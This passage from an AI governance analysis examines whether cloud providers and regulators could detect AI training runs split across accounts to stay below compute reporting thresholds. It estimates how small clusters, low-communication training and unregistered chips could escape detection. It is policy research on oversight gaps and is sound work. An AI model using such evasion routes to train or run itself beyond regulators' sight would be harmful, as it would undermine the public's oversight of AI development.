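An operator who rents chips leaves records with the cloud provider, but if the operator divides a run among several accounts or providers, each record may show only a small job. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. They propose a remedy similar to the one used in banking, in which providers would identify their customers and share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator.

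First, each provider would sort its own jobs by total operations, speed, and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three cutoffs, or one the customer declares as training, would count as training. A job above one or two would count as potentially training, and the provider would ignore the rest. The regulator would then add up a customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total exceeded the legal threshold, inspectors would investigate.

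The second step can only add up jobs that the first step flagged. If one provider sets its cutoffs too high, keeps poor records or doesn't take part, its share of the run is missing from the total. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, which makes cooperation manageable. However, many more providers can rent out 64 H100s. Kryś and colleagues add that work on customer identification and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

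The proposal is a logical argument that nobody has tested on real cloud records. Seferis and Fist acknowledged that it would fail if parallel jobs could train with almost no communication, but they thought even a thousandfold reduction would leave a detectable amount of traffic. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training would have required. Each contributor still sent about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes. A provider could measure that, but many ordinary customers send more.

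The cutoffs are also far too high to catch most post-training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold. Applying the same ratio to MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP gives a cutoff of 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs a million dollars, so providers would have to report every job costing more than about $1,000. Many of these would be ordinary inference, since exceeding any one cutoff is enough to flag a job.

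### Which post-training runs could be found

The next table shows how long some of the runs described earlier would take on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unregistered.

| Run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| s1 | 26 minutes |
| Distilling DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, training only | 3 days |
| The hospital run or the prohibited research run | 40 days |
| All the stages in Gnani's ledger | 138 days |
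| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 260 days, but the model is too large to train there |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 | At least 85 years |

These methods could easily detect a run the size of Composer 2.5's. Finishing it in six months at 10% utilisation would take about 11,000 H100s. Satellites could probably spot a single site with that many chips. If the chips were spread over small clusters, investigators could look for hundreds of sites, a large workforce and chip purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

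R1-Zero's training run would be harder to detect. Finishing it in a month would take about 140 chips. MIRI's agreement would require the owner to register them, but a cluster of that size has no distinctive appearance from outside. A good chip register or a cloud provider's records could reveal the chips. Without either, inspectors would probably need information from an insider.

The prohibited research run used 64 H100s for ten days, so the owner would have had to register that cluster too. But the run would take only a month longer on 16 H100s, and no proposal would require the owner to register a cluster that small. Scher and colleagues say the registration threshold might have to be lowered to eight H100s. On eight H100s, the research run would take 80 days and s1 would take 52 minutes. The $8 RL run used two smaller chips, so it would still be far below the threshold.
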